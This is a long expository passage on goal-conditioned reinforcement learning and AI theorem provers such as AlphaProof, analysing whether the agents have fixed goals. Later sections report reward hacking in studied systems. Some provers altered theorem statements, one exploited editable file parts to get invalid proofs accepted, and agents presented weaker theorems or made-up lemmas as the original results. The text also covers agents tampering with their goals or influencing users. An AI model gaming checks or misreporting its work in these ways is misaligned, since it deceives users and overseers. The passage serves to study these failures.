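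Researchers still use goal-conditioned policies, mostly in simulation. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained them on nine tasks, such as walking a robot through a maze and pushing a cylinder to a given spot. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, used two policies in one agent for a fruit-gathering game. An upper policy, trained on reward, chooses the goal, and a lower policy chooses movements to reach it. Switching from apples to plums gives the lower policy a new goal, but for the upper policy plums are only another way to earn reward, just as the graph conjecture was only another way for Paula, the mathematician who works for the fee, to get paid.

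### A goal as a pair

Colas and colleagues define what a goal is in this setting. They start from psychology, where a goal is a mental representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approaching or avoiding. For reinforcement learning they turn this into a pair,

$$g = (z_g, R_g),$$

where z_g is a compact encoding of the goal and R_g is a function that measures whether, or how nearly, the agent has achieved it. If the goal is to be in cell 3 of a corridor, the encoding could be the number 3, and the function would return 1 in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere. One function with an extra argument, R(· | z_g), can supply all the separate functions R_g, just as the checker's V(T, p) supplies a separate test for each theorem.

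Changing how the goal is encoded can greatly affect a policy's success, even when the achievement function stays the same. On one of the cylinder tasks, policies that Swaminathan and colleagues gave the target's raw coordinates succeeded in 4.4 percent of attempts, while those given the direction and distance to the target in a space the network had learned succeeded in 74.2 percent. Enlarging the raw-coordinate networks to match the size of the others barely helped.

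After training, the policy usually receives only the encoding, and the achievement function stays with whoever scores the run. A user who types in a new target has chosen a new pair but has given the network only the encoding. The retargeting and fixed-drive readings disagree about what, if anything, the network has in place of the achievement function. Nothing in the pair corresponds to the psychologists' word "committed".

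### Folding the goal into the state

In the usual set-up, the goal stays the same for a whole episode, meaning one run from start to finish. There is then a second way to describe the same problem. Treat the goal as part of the state by writing x = (s, g), and define a single reward on these pairs, R(x) = r(s, g). Actions change s as before and leave g alone. Over an episode of H steps, the total reward is

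$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} R(x_t) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t, g_t) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t, g).$$

The first equality is the definition of R, and the second holds because g never changes. The policy is the same function in both descriptions, since π(a | x) is another way of writing π(a | s, g). So every policy has the same total reward under both descriptions, and the same policies are optimal.

A small network may have to do worse on some goals to do better on others, and the best compromise depends on how often each goal comes up. The equivalence still holds, because the distribution over goals becomes part of the distribution over starting states, with the same probabilities.

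Treating the goal as part of the input is standard. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) uses the word "context" for the part of the state that stays fixed during an episode, which can represent a task, a goal or an environment. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the context is also part of the state and can be thought of as defining the task. *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment* (2021) shows two network designs, one that joins state and goal into a single input and another that processes them separately before combining the results.

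The mathematics therefore permits both readings. A reader can defend the retargeting reading by citing the family r(·, g), which has a different reward function for each goal, or the fixed-drive reading by citing R, which is the same for all goals.

### A corridor of five cells

Suppose an agent starts in cell 1 of a corridor with cells numbered 1 to 5 and has ten steps. On each step it moves left, moves right or stays where it is, and it earns a point if it ends the step in the goal cell, g. With g = 5, the best it can do is move right four times and then stay there, which earns a point on each of steps 4 to 10, for a total of 7. With g = 3, it can arrive on step 2 and earn 9.

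On the first description, there are five reward functions, and changing g from 5 to 3 replaces one with another. The second description can be pictured as a single board of 25 squares, one for each combination of cell and goal. The goal determines the row, and the agent moves along it. The agent earns a point on each of the five diagonal squares, where the cell matches the goal. Changing the goal only starts the agent in a different row of the same board. The agent's moves are the same under both descriptions, so they can't show which one is right.

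### An action that rewrites the goal

The tie lasts only as long as g stays fixed. Suppose the agent can also spend a step rewriting g to the number of the cell where it is standing. The goal at step t, g_t, can now differ from the original goal, g_0, so there are two totals to choose from:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{10} r(s_t, g_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{10} r(s_t, g_0).$$

With a start in cell 1 and an original goal of 5, three plans give these results:

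| Plan | Points if the current goal counts | Points if the original goal counts |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to cell 5 and stay | 7 | 7 |
| Rewrite the goal to 1 and stay | 10 | 0 |
| Rewrite the goal to 1, then walk to cell 5 anyway | 1 | 6 |

The agent should rewrite g immediately if it is scored on the current goal, but leave g alone if it is scored on the original goal, because rewriting then loses at least one point and possibly all seven.

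This is the swap test in formal terms. The incentive to rewrite the goal grows as the goal gets harder to reach. Rewriting gains nothing over walking if the goal is one cell away, but it gains three points if the goal is four cells away. If a wall blocked the corridor, walking would earn nothing and rewriting would still earn 10 points.

Ordinary training doesn't determine which of the two a policy will do when the new action becomes available. The two totals were equal in every episode where g was fixed, so even a policy that learned to play perfectly from all 25 squares could do either.

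Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved general results of this kind for three types of agent in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. The differences are easiest to see if rewriting takes no time, so the agent can move and rewrite in the same step.

A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the goal it will have then. It expects 10 points from rewriting g, so it rewrites it. An *ignorant* agent judges by its present goal but assumes that rewriting g won't change how it acts. It expects 7 points for cell 5 either way, so it is indifferent. If it happens to rewrite g to 1, its later steps will follow the new goal and earn nothing for cell 5. A *realistic* agent also judges by its present goal but foresees this change in its behavior. It expects 7 points if it keeps g and 0 if it rewrites it, so it leaves g alone.

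Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program with a faulty text interface, through which it could type a command that makes every outcome count as perfect. The hedonistic agent types the command, but the realistic agent doesn't, because afterwards it would be worse at winning. They point out that their theorem does not cover an agent that leaves its goal alone and tampers with the chessboard program to get a false report of winning. Similarly, a prover that passes the swap test could still exploit a faulty checker by submitting an invalid proof of the theorem it was given.

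### When someone else changes the goal

An agent that refuses to rewrite its own goal can also resist other people's changes to it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The settings at first reward rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects them to reward diamonds, and the agent can also change the settings itself by stepping on certain tiles. An agent that maximises whatever reward it will receive changes the settings to reward both objects and collects both. An agent that judges by its present settings and foresees the effects of a change avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that judges by its present settings but ignores those effects neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it ends up collecting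 diamonds as intended.

An awkward consequence of the retargeting reading is that a prover with the target theorem as its goal would have some reason to prevent anyone from replacing the theorem, if it could plan far enough ahead. A prover that accepts every replacement might not plan that far, might ignore how the replacement affects its later behaviour, or might never have had the theorem as its goal.

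The fixed-drive reading doesn't always predict rewriting either. Enzo, who enjoys solving what people set him, corresponds to an agent whose score depends on the goal that the *operator* last set. This agent would gain nothing by rewriting g, but it might gain by influencing the operator. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case. A recommender system earns points according to what its user, Bob, thinks at each step. It loses 100 points the first time it shows him conspiracy theories, but this makes him want them, and it earns 100 each time it shows them after that, so the best policy for any run longer than two steps is to convert him.

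Putting the goal into the state doesn't settle which total should count, as Carroll and colleagues also argue. They prove that for any chosen way of scoring, there is always an equivalent problem with a single fixed reward. In the corridor, one can add the original goal to the state and use r(s, g_0), so an agent that refuses to rewrite its goal can also be described with one reward. The swap test can show whether the agent's behaviour depends on matching its current target or on reaching the one it first received, but not whether the agent "really" has one reward or many. The two readings are worth distinguishing because of this difference in behaviour.

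Even that inference has an exception. Carroll and colleagues imagine Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that cares only about his original ambition will push him into poetry and so change what he wants. Changing a goal can therefore be the best way to achieve the original one. Similarly, a prover that switches from its theorem to an easier lemma may need the lemma to prove the theorem, so the swap test is fair only if the easier target doesn't help prove the harder one.

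### From the corridor to a prover

The parts of the corridor have natural counterparts in a prover that works tactic by tactic.

| Corridor | Prover |
|---|---|
| Goal g | Target theorem T |
| State s: the agent's cell | Proof state: the statements still open, with their assumptions |
| Action a: a move | Tactic |
| What each move does | What Lean does with each tactic |
| Reward r(s, g) | The checker's verdict on a proof of T |

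For a prover that writes whole proofs in one pass, the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

The analogy works well for scoring. Training holds T fixed during each attempt and averages the results over many theorems, just as goal-conditioned training averages over goals. A rewritten theorem, like a rewritten goal, can also be scored in two ways. A checker that only looks for errors in the returned file scores the proof against the current statement, while a tool like Axiom Math's verify_proof, which also compares the file with the original statement, scores it against the original. The choice of checker therefore matters in training if a prover can edit the statement, as some provers have done.

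The analogy is weaker for the goal. Cell 5 is a state the agent can reach, but a theorem is not a proof state that the prover tries to reach. As with the backward chainer, one could equally well make T the *starting* state and an empty list the goal. Putting T in the place of g therefore already slightly favours the retargeting reading.

A prover also doesn't have to keep T separate from the proof state. Once a tactic has split the theorem into subgoals, the prover can continue from the list of subgoals alone. Similarly, an agent in cell 2 with goal 5 could work from the instruction "three cells to the right", which contains neither number. Swaminathan and colleagues' better policies received their targets in roughly this form. A prover that keeps only these subgoals may have no separate record of the target to find or edit.

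Proving a theorem also differs from reaching a cell in a grid because we usually can't tell in advance how long a proof will be or whether one exists, whereas we can count the cells to the goal. A prover might therefore fail to swap its target only because it can't tell which theorem is easier.

### What stays fixed may be knowledge

The fixed-drive reading relies on something already in the network that lets it work on a new theorem. This might be a model of the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a goal-conditioned agent that is competent at enough goals must have learned such a model, meaning a good approximation to the probability that a given action leads from one state to another.

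Their goals can be sequences, such as reaching one state, then taking a certain action, then returning. Let n be the greatest number of steps in such a sequence, and suppose that for every goal the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then someone who knows only how the agent responds to different goals can work out an estimate P̂ with

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

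The estimate is off by at most about 0.11 when the probability is 0.5, sequences have up to 51 steps and δ = 0.1. It becomes more accurate with longer sequences and fewer failures.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) illustrates the setting with five states in a line and moves that sometimes fail, which is close to the corridor. Suppose moving right from the middle cell works 70 percent of the time, and the agent is asked to make ten attempts and succeed either at most r times or more than r times, with a different first action for each option. At r = 6, "more than r" is the better bet, because the chance of six or fewer successes is only 35 percent. At r = 7, the chance of seven or fewer is 62 percent, so a good agent switches to "at most r". An observer can infer from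 this switch that the probability is near 0.7, without looking inside the agent or asking it for a prediction.

Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe.

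The result doesn't transfer directly to provers. It assumes a finite environment where every state can be reached from every other, but there are infinitely many possible proof states, and no tactic leads from a finished proof back to an open theorem. Proving one theorem is also a single goal rather than a sequence of goals, and the bound is uninformative for single goals. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next state without having learned these probabilities at all.

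An alternative explanation does carry over. A prover that can start on any theorem may have stable knowledge of what tactics do, which would serve the prime conjecture and the graph conjecture equally well. This knowledge would be in the weights before the prover received either conjecture, as the fixed-drive reading requires of a drive, but it wouldn't favour any outcome. Richens and colleagues derive the model from both the agent's behaviour and the goals, so they take the goals as given and don't look for a further goal behind them.

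A defender of the fixed-drive reading can point out that knowledge alone doesn't start a proof, and that something else must turn the knowledge and the target into tactics. But a fixed procedure for acting on targets could do that without being a goal itself. Moreover, the theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct a model, not that the agent uses the model when it acts, so it doesn't refute the heuristics reading either.

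### Policies that ignore or misread the goal

All of this assumes that a policy responds correctly to the g it receives, which training doesn't guarantee. In the corridor, a policy that ignores g and always walks to cell 5 looks perfect if it is tested only with g = 5. Over all five goals it averages 2 points, while the best policy averages 8.8. A policy can also misread the goal. If it treats 5 as 4, it walks to cell 4 and stays there, which scores nothing when g = 5 but would score 8 points if g were 4.

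*Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a notation that fits this case, in which the policy works from one goal and the reward from another. With g for the requested goal and ḡ for the one that the policy acts on, the value is

$$V_{r^{g}}^{\pi^{\bar g}}(s) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r^{g}(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

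where the actions come from the policy for ḡ, and γ is a number that can give later rewards less weight. Misreading means that ḡ differs from g. A user who changes the input from 5 to 3 has changed g for certain, but has changed ḡ only if the network responds to the difference.

Failures are common, with average success rates in Swaminathan and colleagues' main comparison ranging from 0 to about 74 percent, depending on the task and method. A policy with a low success rate may still be using its goal input correctly but be unable to reach the goal. A better test than the success rate is to keep the state the same, change the goal input and see whether the actions change. In controlled mazes, Swaminathan and colleagues found that the direction they supplied affected the policy's actions.

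A prover that misreads its target, by overlooking a hypothesis or confusing two similar statements, may produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem, just as a prover that deliberately chose an easier one would. Even if the wrong theorems were nearly always easier than the right ones, that wouldn't show that the prover preferred them, because a prover that misreads at random will also prove mostly the easier ones.

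## AlphaProof: a theorem, its negation, and training for one target

AlphaProof, a prover that Google DeepMind announced in 2024, works tactic by tactic, so the comparison between the corridor and a prover fits it well. But its target changes in ways that have no counterpart in the corridor. In training, the network had to refute statements as well as prove them. On hard problems, its weights can keep changing while it works. In a 2026 system, a language model sets its targets.

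### A network inside a search

Hubert and colleagues built AlphaProof by combining a three-billion-parameter network with a tree search. The network reads the current proof state as the text Lean shows to a human user. It outputs six candidate tactics at a time and an estimate of how many more tactics the proof needs. If the proof has split into branches, the estimate is for the longest one.

The search tree starts with a single state, the theorem. The search follows the most promising path to a state it hasn't expanded, gets tactics for it from the network, runs them in Lean and discards those that fail. It then passes the network's estimate for that state back up the path, and repeats. At each state s along the way, it takes the tactic a with the highest value of

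$$Q(s,a) + c(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \gamma^{-V(s,a)-1}.$$

V(s, a) is minus the estimated number of tactics still needed. With γ = 0.99, Q is 1 if one tactic remains, about 0.91 if ten remain and 0.68 if forty remain. N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried a tactic, so the second term favours tactics tried less often, and c(s) sets the weight of that term. The network's probabilities, π, have little effect here. In the supplement to the paper, Hubert and colleagues give τ as 200, which turns a probability of 0.5 into 0.997 and a probability of 0.01 into 0.977. The network therefore guides the search mainly through the tactics it proposes and its estimates of how many tactics remain.

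### Where the theorem enters

The target theorem is the first text the network reads and the root of the search tree. It also appears with the finished proof in the file that Lean checks at the end.

AlphaProof is one of the provers that can continue from subgoals alone, so its network may not receive the theorem again after the first tactic. Suppose the target is "P and Q". A tactic splits it into P and Q, and the software makes a separate state for each goal. The text for P is then the same as if P had been the target from the start, so the network's estimate and tactic probabilities are the same too. Only the search tree records that the proof also needs Q.

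This is awkward for the retargeting reading. If the network's goal is whatever statement it was last given, its goal changes at almost every step of the search, and the user's theorem is its goal only at the root. If the goal is instead the user's theorem throughout, it belongs to the network and the tree together, and programmers wrote the part that stores it. A defender can accept this, since a goal doesn't have to be in the weights, but would have to concede that the goal isn't learned.

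The fixed-drive reading is easier to defend, because a network that always tried to complete the proof from its current state in as few tactics as possible would treat P the same way wherever it came from. But a network with no drive would also do this if it had learned which tactics tend to work on which states. The training method makes this second explanation quite plausible, because Hubert and colleagues discarded failed attempts and trained the network to predict the tactics in successful ones, along with some tactics from human-written proofs.

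Provers that write a whole proof in one pass, by contrast, get no report of the proof state after each step and have to work it out, as Kripner and Straka explain. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 has the theorem in its input until the proof ends, so the theorem itself could influence every step.

### One network for proofs and refutations

Hubert and colleagues trained AlphaProof on about 80 million Lean statements, which a language model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. The translations weren't always faithful, and some of the statements were false. A program called the matchmaker picked statements and randomly assigned the network to try to prove or disprove each one, with a 50 percent chance of either assignment, according to the supplement.

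To set up a disproof, the software replaces the statement with its negation. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n is false. Its negation is that the value is not prime for some n, and a proof can use n = 40, which gives 1681, or 41². The network receives the negated statement as an ordinary proof state, so it doesn't need to represent the task as a refutation.

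Write a(X) for the rate at which the checker accepts the network's proofs of X. If proofs score 1 or 0 and the matchmaker draws statements from D without favouring any, the training objective becomes

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{T \sim D}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\,a(T) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a(\neg T)\Big].$$

This is the same objective as before on a larger collection, in which every statement comes with its negation. If Lean is consistent, a(T) and a(¬T) can't both be above zero, so even a perfect prover would score at most 0.5. (AlphaProof's real scoring counts tactics, and its matchmaker favours statements that the network solves only some of the time.)

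The simplest candidate for a single drive that fits this training is a drive to prove whatever statement is open. Refuting T is the same thing as proving ¬T, so a network with this drive would need nothing extra to handle refutations. The 50 percent rate is therefore little evidence for the drive, since negation only adds more statements to prove. The drive can't be to see T proved, because the network gets ¬T just as often. A drive to find out whether T is true fits better, but the network would have to treat T and ¬T as two answers to one question, and it receives only one of them at a time.

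The retargeting reading is also consistent with refutations. It implies that the same weights have one goal on one run and an incompatible goal on the next, but people's goals can change this way too. Enzo, who enjoys solving the problems people set him, could look for a proof of a statement on Monday and a counterexample to it on Tuesday.

At least half of the matchmaker's random assignments can't succeed, because at most one of T and ¬T has a proof. When the network gets a statement with no proof, it fails and its weights don't change. Training therefore didn't reinforce avoiding false statements or switching sides. If the designers had made "negate the statement" an available tactic and accepted disproofs as successes, training would have reinforced switching whenever it led to a proof. The resulting network would have behaved much more as if it had a drive to settle whether T is true.

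Even if there is one drive, proving and refuting may take different skills. *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes proving true statements and finding counterexamples to false ones as complementary skills, and argues that AI research has mostly neglected counterexamples. AlphaProof needed to refute statements at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where several problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Google's Gemini model guessed 500 answers, and AlphaProof searched for up to ten minutes on each guess. It disproved 99 percent of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98 percent for problem 2, but only 7 percent for problem 6, the hardest in the competition.

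Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof as generating these candidate answers itself. In Hubert and colleagues' later, more detailed account, the answers came from Gemini, so AlphaProof's network had no influence over which statements it had to prove or refute.

### Training for one target

If search alone doesn't solve a problem, AlphaProof can continue training on it. Gemini writes variants of the target, such as simpler cases, generalisations, analogous problems and possible lemmas. Another program makes small systematic changes to the target's hypotheses and conclusion. Promising variants are varied again, which produces hundreds of thousands of statements for each target. A copy of the trained network then tries to prove or disprove the target and its variants, and learns from its successes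 as before. Once it has proved the target, the matchmaker stops assigning that problem and its variants. AlphaProof solved three problems at the 2024 olympiad, each after two to three days of this training.

Hubert and colleagues tested search and test-time training on formal-IMO, a set of 258 past olympiad problems that experts had translated into Lean. The table shows the share of problems solved and the average computing used per problem, in TPU-hours or TPU-days. A TPU-hour is one hour of use of one of Google's AI chips.

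| Subject | Search, 2 TPU-minutes | Search, 12 TPU-hours | Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | Test-time training, 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| Number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| Combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |

The rates with test-time training are higher in every subject, but training also used far more computing. Its budgets of 50 and 500 TPU-days are 100 and 1,000 times the 12 TPU-hours used for search alone. In number theory, search alone gained 22.7 percentage points when its budget grew 360-fold, with no change to the weights. The published results don't include a 50-TPU-day search without training, so more searching might account for some of the next 9 points. On 20 geometry problems from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates, the rates with test-time training were lower (30 and 35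 percent, against 39.5 percent for the 12-hour search), though with so few problems this could be chance.

The main training run provides better evidence that changing the weights can do something extra search can't. The final network solved about 30 percent of past olympiad problems with only 300 rounds of search, and earlier versions couldn't match that rate even with far more search.

If test-time training does help, it may have given the network a new goal or only more skill. The changed weights don't show which. Someone who studies number theory for three days to solve a problem has changed a good deal, but may still want exactly what they wanted before. The success condition, V(T, ·), is also the same before and after training.

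The way the weights change suggests that training adds skill. Failed attempts are discarded, so the network can't learn from T itself until it proves T, and the attempts on T stop once it does. Until then it learns from the variants and from a stock of older examples. So "training on T" mostly reinforces proofs and refutations of statements that resemble T. The same run can also train one set of weights for several unrelated targets. If this training gave the network goals, it would presumably have all of those targets as goals at once, even while working on only one.

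Rute expressed a similar view in a conversation on the Lean community's chat forum (Rute and Josephson, 2024). Before the details of AlphaProof were public, Rute suggested that reinforcement learning could let many searches for one proof share their findings. On this view, the changed weights are rather like a shared notebook for all the searches.

But practice can also create goals, as when Kate came to value surgery for itself. After training on enough variants, a network might come to favour statements like T for their own sake. One test would be to give the specialised network an unrelated theorem and see whether it keeps introducing T or its variants as intermediate claims where they don't help. A positive result would be hard to interpret, since a habit left over from training would look the same. The solve rates don't test for this, because they only cover the problems the network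 specialised in.

### Lemmas set by a language model

In AlphaProof Nexus, which Tsoukalas and colleagues described in May 2026, a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, plans the proof and uses AlphaProof as a tool. The language model receives a Lean file with a theorem and "sorry" in place of the proof. It edits the file, often by adding lemmas that also end in "sorry", and sends the unproved parts to AlphaProof. AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. The software puts proofs directly into the file and adds disproofs and failure messages to the language model's prompt. In this system, AlphaProof only searches and does no test-time training.

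The language model uses a lemma as a means of proving the theorem, while AlphaProof treats the lemma as its whole target. Disproving the lemma is a setback for the language model's plan, but AlphaProof's training counted disproofs as successes, just like proofs. The software stores every result under a code computed from the lemma and its assumptions. If another attempt needs the same lemma, the software retrieves the result without running AlphaProof again, even if that attempt is at a different theorem.

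On the retargeting reading, each of these lemmas is as much a new goal for AlphaProof as a theorem from a user. AlphaProof's input doesn't indicate whether a problem is the first in a chain or a subproblem, but that difference matters for the proposal to retarget an internal search.

The full system, which solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems, also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalogue of number sequences and their properties. Gemini had translated these conjectures into Lean. To guard against mistranslation, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right opening terms of its sequence.

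Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried other systems on the nine Erdős problems. AlphaProof alone solved none of them, using about 64 TPU-hours per problem. A basic agent with the language model and Lean but without AlphaProof solved all nine, though it cost more on the harder ones. The language model evidently did most of the planning. If any learned part of the system pursues the user's theorem from start to finish, it is more likely the language model than AlphaProof.

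### A theorem with a blank in it

The language model can edit the file, so the user marks the parts it may change. One kind of marker encloses space for definitions, lemmas and proof steps. Another encloses a value that the agent can choose, which is the answer in some problems.

Erdős problem 125 has both. Let A be the set of numbers whose digits in base 3 are all 0 or 1, and B the same for base 4. The problem asks whether the sums of a number from A and a number from B have positive *lower density*, meaning that they always make up at least some fixed share of the numbers up to N once N is large enough. The Lean theorem has the form

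$$\text{answer}(\,\square\,) \;\leftrightarrow\; 0 < \underline{d}(A + B),$$

where the underlined d stands for lower density and the agent fills in the blank. "True" makes the theorem equivalent to the claim, and "False" makes it equivalent to the claim's negation.

The user sets a question, and the agent chooses which theorem to prove. In the example Tsoukalas and colleagues publish, one earlier attempt had "False" in the blank, while the plan under revision had "True". The language model chose "False" and sent four lemmas to AlphaProof, which proved three. The model split the fourth into simpler lemmas, and AlphaProof proved them all.

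Only one of the theorems produced by choosing "True" or "False" can have a proof, so the agent can't use that choice to swap a hard theorem for an easy one. But logically the blank could also contain the right-hand side. The theorem would then read "X if and only if X", which is trivial to prove and doesn't answer the question. If the software allowed this, an agent that only pursued accepted proofs would have a reason to do it, unlike one that wanted to settle the problem. The agent's actual answer, "False", is a genuine solution, but one such success is little evidence of what it would do on a problem it couldn't solve. Experts on the team checked after each solution that the Lean statement matched the original problem.

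The markers are only comments in the file, so a validator enforces them by checking after each session that the agent hasn't altered the target theorem. Another program, SafeVerify, then compares the finished proof with the original specification and checks for tricks such as an added axiom. In the terms of the corridor, the agent is scored on the original goal, except where the user left a blank. The agent gains nothing by rewriting the theorem, so it is only weak evidence about a successful agent's goals that it left the theorem alone.

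People can still change the theorem, and in one case did so after the agent had succeeded. Problem 741 concerns a set A of natural numbers such that the sums of two members of A have positive density. The first part is whether A can always be split into two sets that each have this property. The agent disproved the first Lean version, which used a strict definition of density. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the online catalogue of Erdős's problems, pointed out that Erdős probably meant upper density, a looser notion. The team amended the statement, and the agent proved the new version.

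The people involved could say that their goal was always to answer Erdős's question and that they had corrected their statement of it. The agent worked on each formal statement as written. An agent trying to answer Erdős's question might have questioned the first version instead of refuting it, though this one may have had no way of knowing what Erdős meant.

### The target restated as a lemma

Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined the agent's highest-rated attempts at a random sample of the problems it failed to solve. The agent had often put the whole difficulty into one lemma, which restated the target theorem in slightly different words and ended in "sorry". It did this despite explicit instructions not to. Some other attempts relied on unproved lemmas that the agent had made up but described as known results.

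Restating the target left the original theorem in the file, with "sorry" marking the gap, and the attempt didn't count as a solution, so this was only a little like swapping the target for an easier one. The agent gained nothing from it, whether its goal was to prove the theorem or to get a proof accepted. Such an attempt could still get a good rating, though. A second language model ranked the unfinished attempts, and the system used the higher-ranked ones as starting points for new attempts. The ranking model had instructions to mark down attempts that left out the core insight, but these attempts still ranked highest, perhaps because nothing better was available.

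That isn't enough to conclude that the agent was pursuing high ratings. The ratings decided which attempts the system would build on, but they weren't used to retrain the language model. A model that has learned to break theorems into lemmas may also produce something in that form when it can't find a way to break up the theorem it was given, which would fit the heuristics reading. The sample may also exaggerate the problem, since it covered only failures, and only the attempts that the ranking model rated highly. For practical control, the checks worked better than the instructions. The agent kept restating the target after being told not to, but no file that still contained "sorry" could pass as a proof.

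## Provers that changed the theorem they were given

AlphaProof Nexus gained nothing by changing its target theorem, because a validator rejected any file in which the theorem had changed. Some other provers could change the theorem or its meaning and still earn reward, and they did so more often as training went on. The swap test is designed to detect this behaviour. But their rewards encouraged it, so it is hard to tell what these provers would have done otherwise.

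### Half the reward for an altered theorem

In *GAR*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained two networks together, a statement fuser and a prover. The fuser combines two problems in ordinary language into a harder one, a separate model translates it into Lean, and the prover attempts 16 proofs of it. The fuser's reward is highest for problems that the prover rarely solves and zero for problems that it never solves. Each training step used 1,024 theorems, and the provers were existing models, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B.

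Sometimes the prover changed the Lean statement while working and then proved the new version. Wang and colleagues see this as a side effect of a useful skill. Provers that reason at length learn to go back and correct their own work, and they may "correct" the theorem too. A strict ban would weaken the skill, so Wang and colleagues reduced the reward instead:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,m,$$

where m is 1 if the proof involved an altered statement and 0 otherwise. The fuser also lost reward when its problems led to alterations.

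To test the penalty, they trained a version of Goedel-Prover-V2-8B without it and measured the share of theorems for which at least one of the 16 proofs altered the statement. Over the five steps reported, this share rose from 42.94 percent to 48.18, 60.42, 71.82 and 74.11 percent. With the penalty, it stayed below 40 percent throughout.

The measure counts theorems, so it gives little indication of how many proofs were affected. If each altered theorem had only one altered proof, 74.11 percent of theorems would correspond to less than 5 percent of proofs. Wang and colleagues also removed the penalty from both the fuser and the prover. The fuser then had less incentive to avoid problems that the prover was likely to alter, such as badly stated ones, and this may account for part of the rise.

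The penalty may also have been weaker than it looks. The training used group scoring, so each proof's score depended on the other attempts at the same theorem. If failed proofs earn nothing and the only successes among 16 attempts are four proofs of an altered theorem, each scores about +1.7 whether its reward is 1 or 0.5, because group scoring divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which halves when they do. The penalty makes a difference only if the group also contains a proof of the original theorem. With two successes of each kind, proofs of the original score about +2.3 and proofs of the altered version about +0.9, so training still reinforces alteration, though less strongly.

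This might be why the penalty didn't get rid of the behaviour. On MiniF2F, a standard test of 244 problems, training with the penalty raised the share of altered theorems from 24.18 to 27.05 percent for the Goedel prover and from 6.96 to 13.11 percent for the DeepSeek prover. Wang and colleagues attribute higher rates to better self-correction.

### Changing what surrounds the theorem

A prover can also change what a theorem means without changing its text. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a prover with 560 billion parameters from the Chinese company Meituan. Around step 80 of its reinforcement learning, the pass rate on training problems jumped. The developers traced this to their checking software, which compiled each file and compared the target theorem's definition with the original but let the prover edit everything else.

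Provers need some freedom to edit the file, because long proofs often use extra lemmas and definitions. But a theorem's meaning depends on the surrounding code, including the definitions of its terms. The network had learned to exploit the editable parts of the file to get invalid work accepted.

The developers wrote a stricter checker that examines the structure of the whole file and resumed training from step 80. They then compared the affected and repaired models on 1,024 training problems.

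| Files that pass | Affected model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Compilation and the check on the target theorem | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| All of these and the strict check | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

Only four of the affected model's compiled files failed the check on the target theorem, but 713 of the rest failed the strict check, so comparing only the theorem with the original would have missed nearly all the cheating. The affected model also produced fewer valid proofs than the repaired one, despite its much higher apparent success rate.

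The repaired model still produced 203 files that passed the older checks but failed the strict one. Its training had resumed from about the point where the pass rate jumped, so it may have already learned some of the tricks. The strict checker also catches tricks other than proving a different theorem, such as using unproved axioms, so it is unclear how many failures in either column come from changed theorems.

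### Weaker theorems from finished models

Commercial language models also change problems when nobody is training them on the task. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a system of AI agents that writes research proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. When they experimented with Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, they found that the models sometimes proved a subtly different statement and presented it as the original. A model might strengthen an assumption, weaken the conclusion, change a quantifier or prove only a special case.

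An and colleagues call changing the theorem a form of reward hacking, in which the model aims for something that looks like a valid proof. They don't report how often it happened, and the behaviour alone can't show that the model had that aim. They address the problem by having a separate agent compare the problem statement with the original word by word.

Altered statements may not be the most common fault in proofs written by language models. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) lists "silent reformulation" as one of four failure modes, but an audit of eight proofs traced every failure to unjustified premises. Eight proofs are too few to estimate how often models alter statements.

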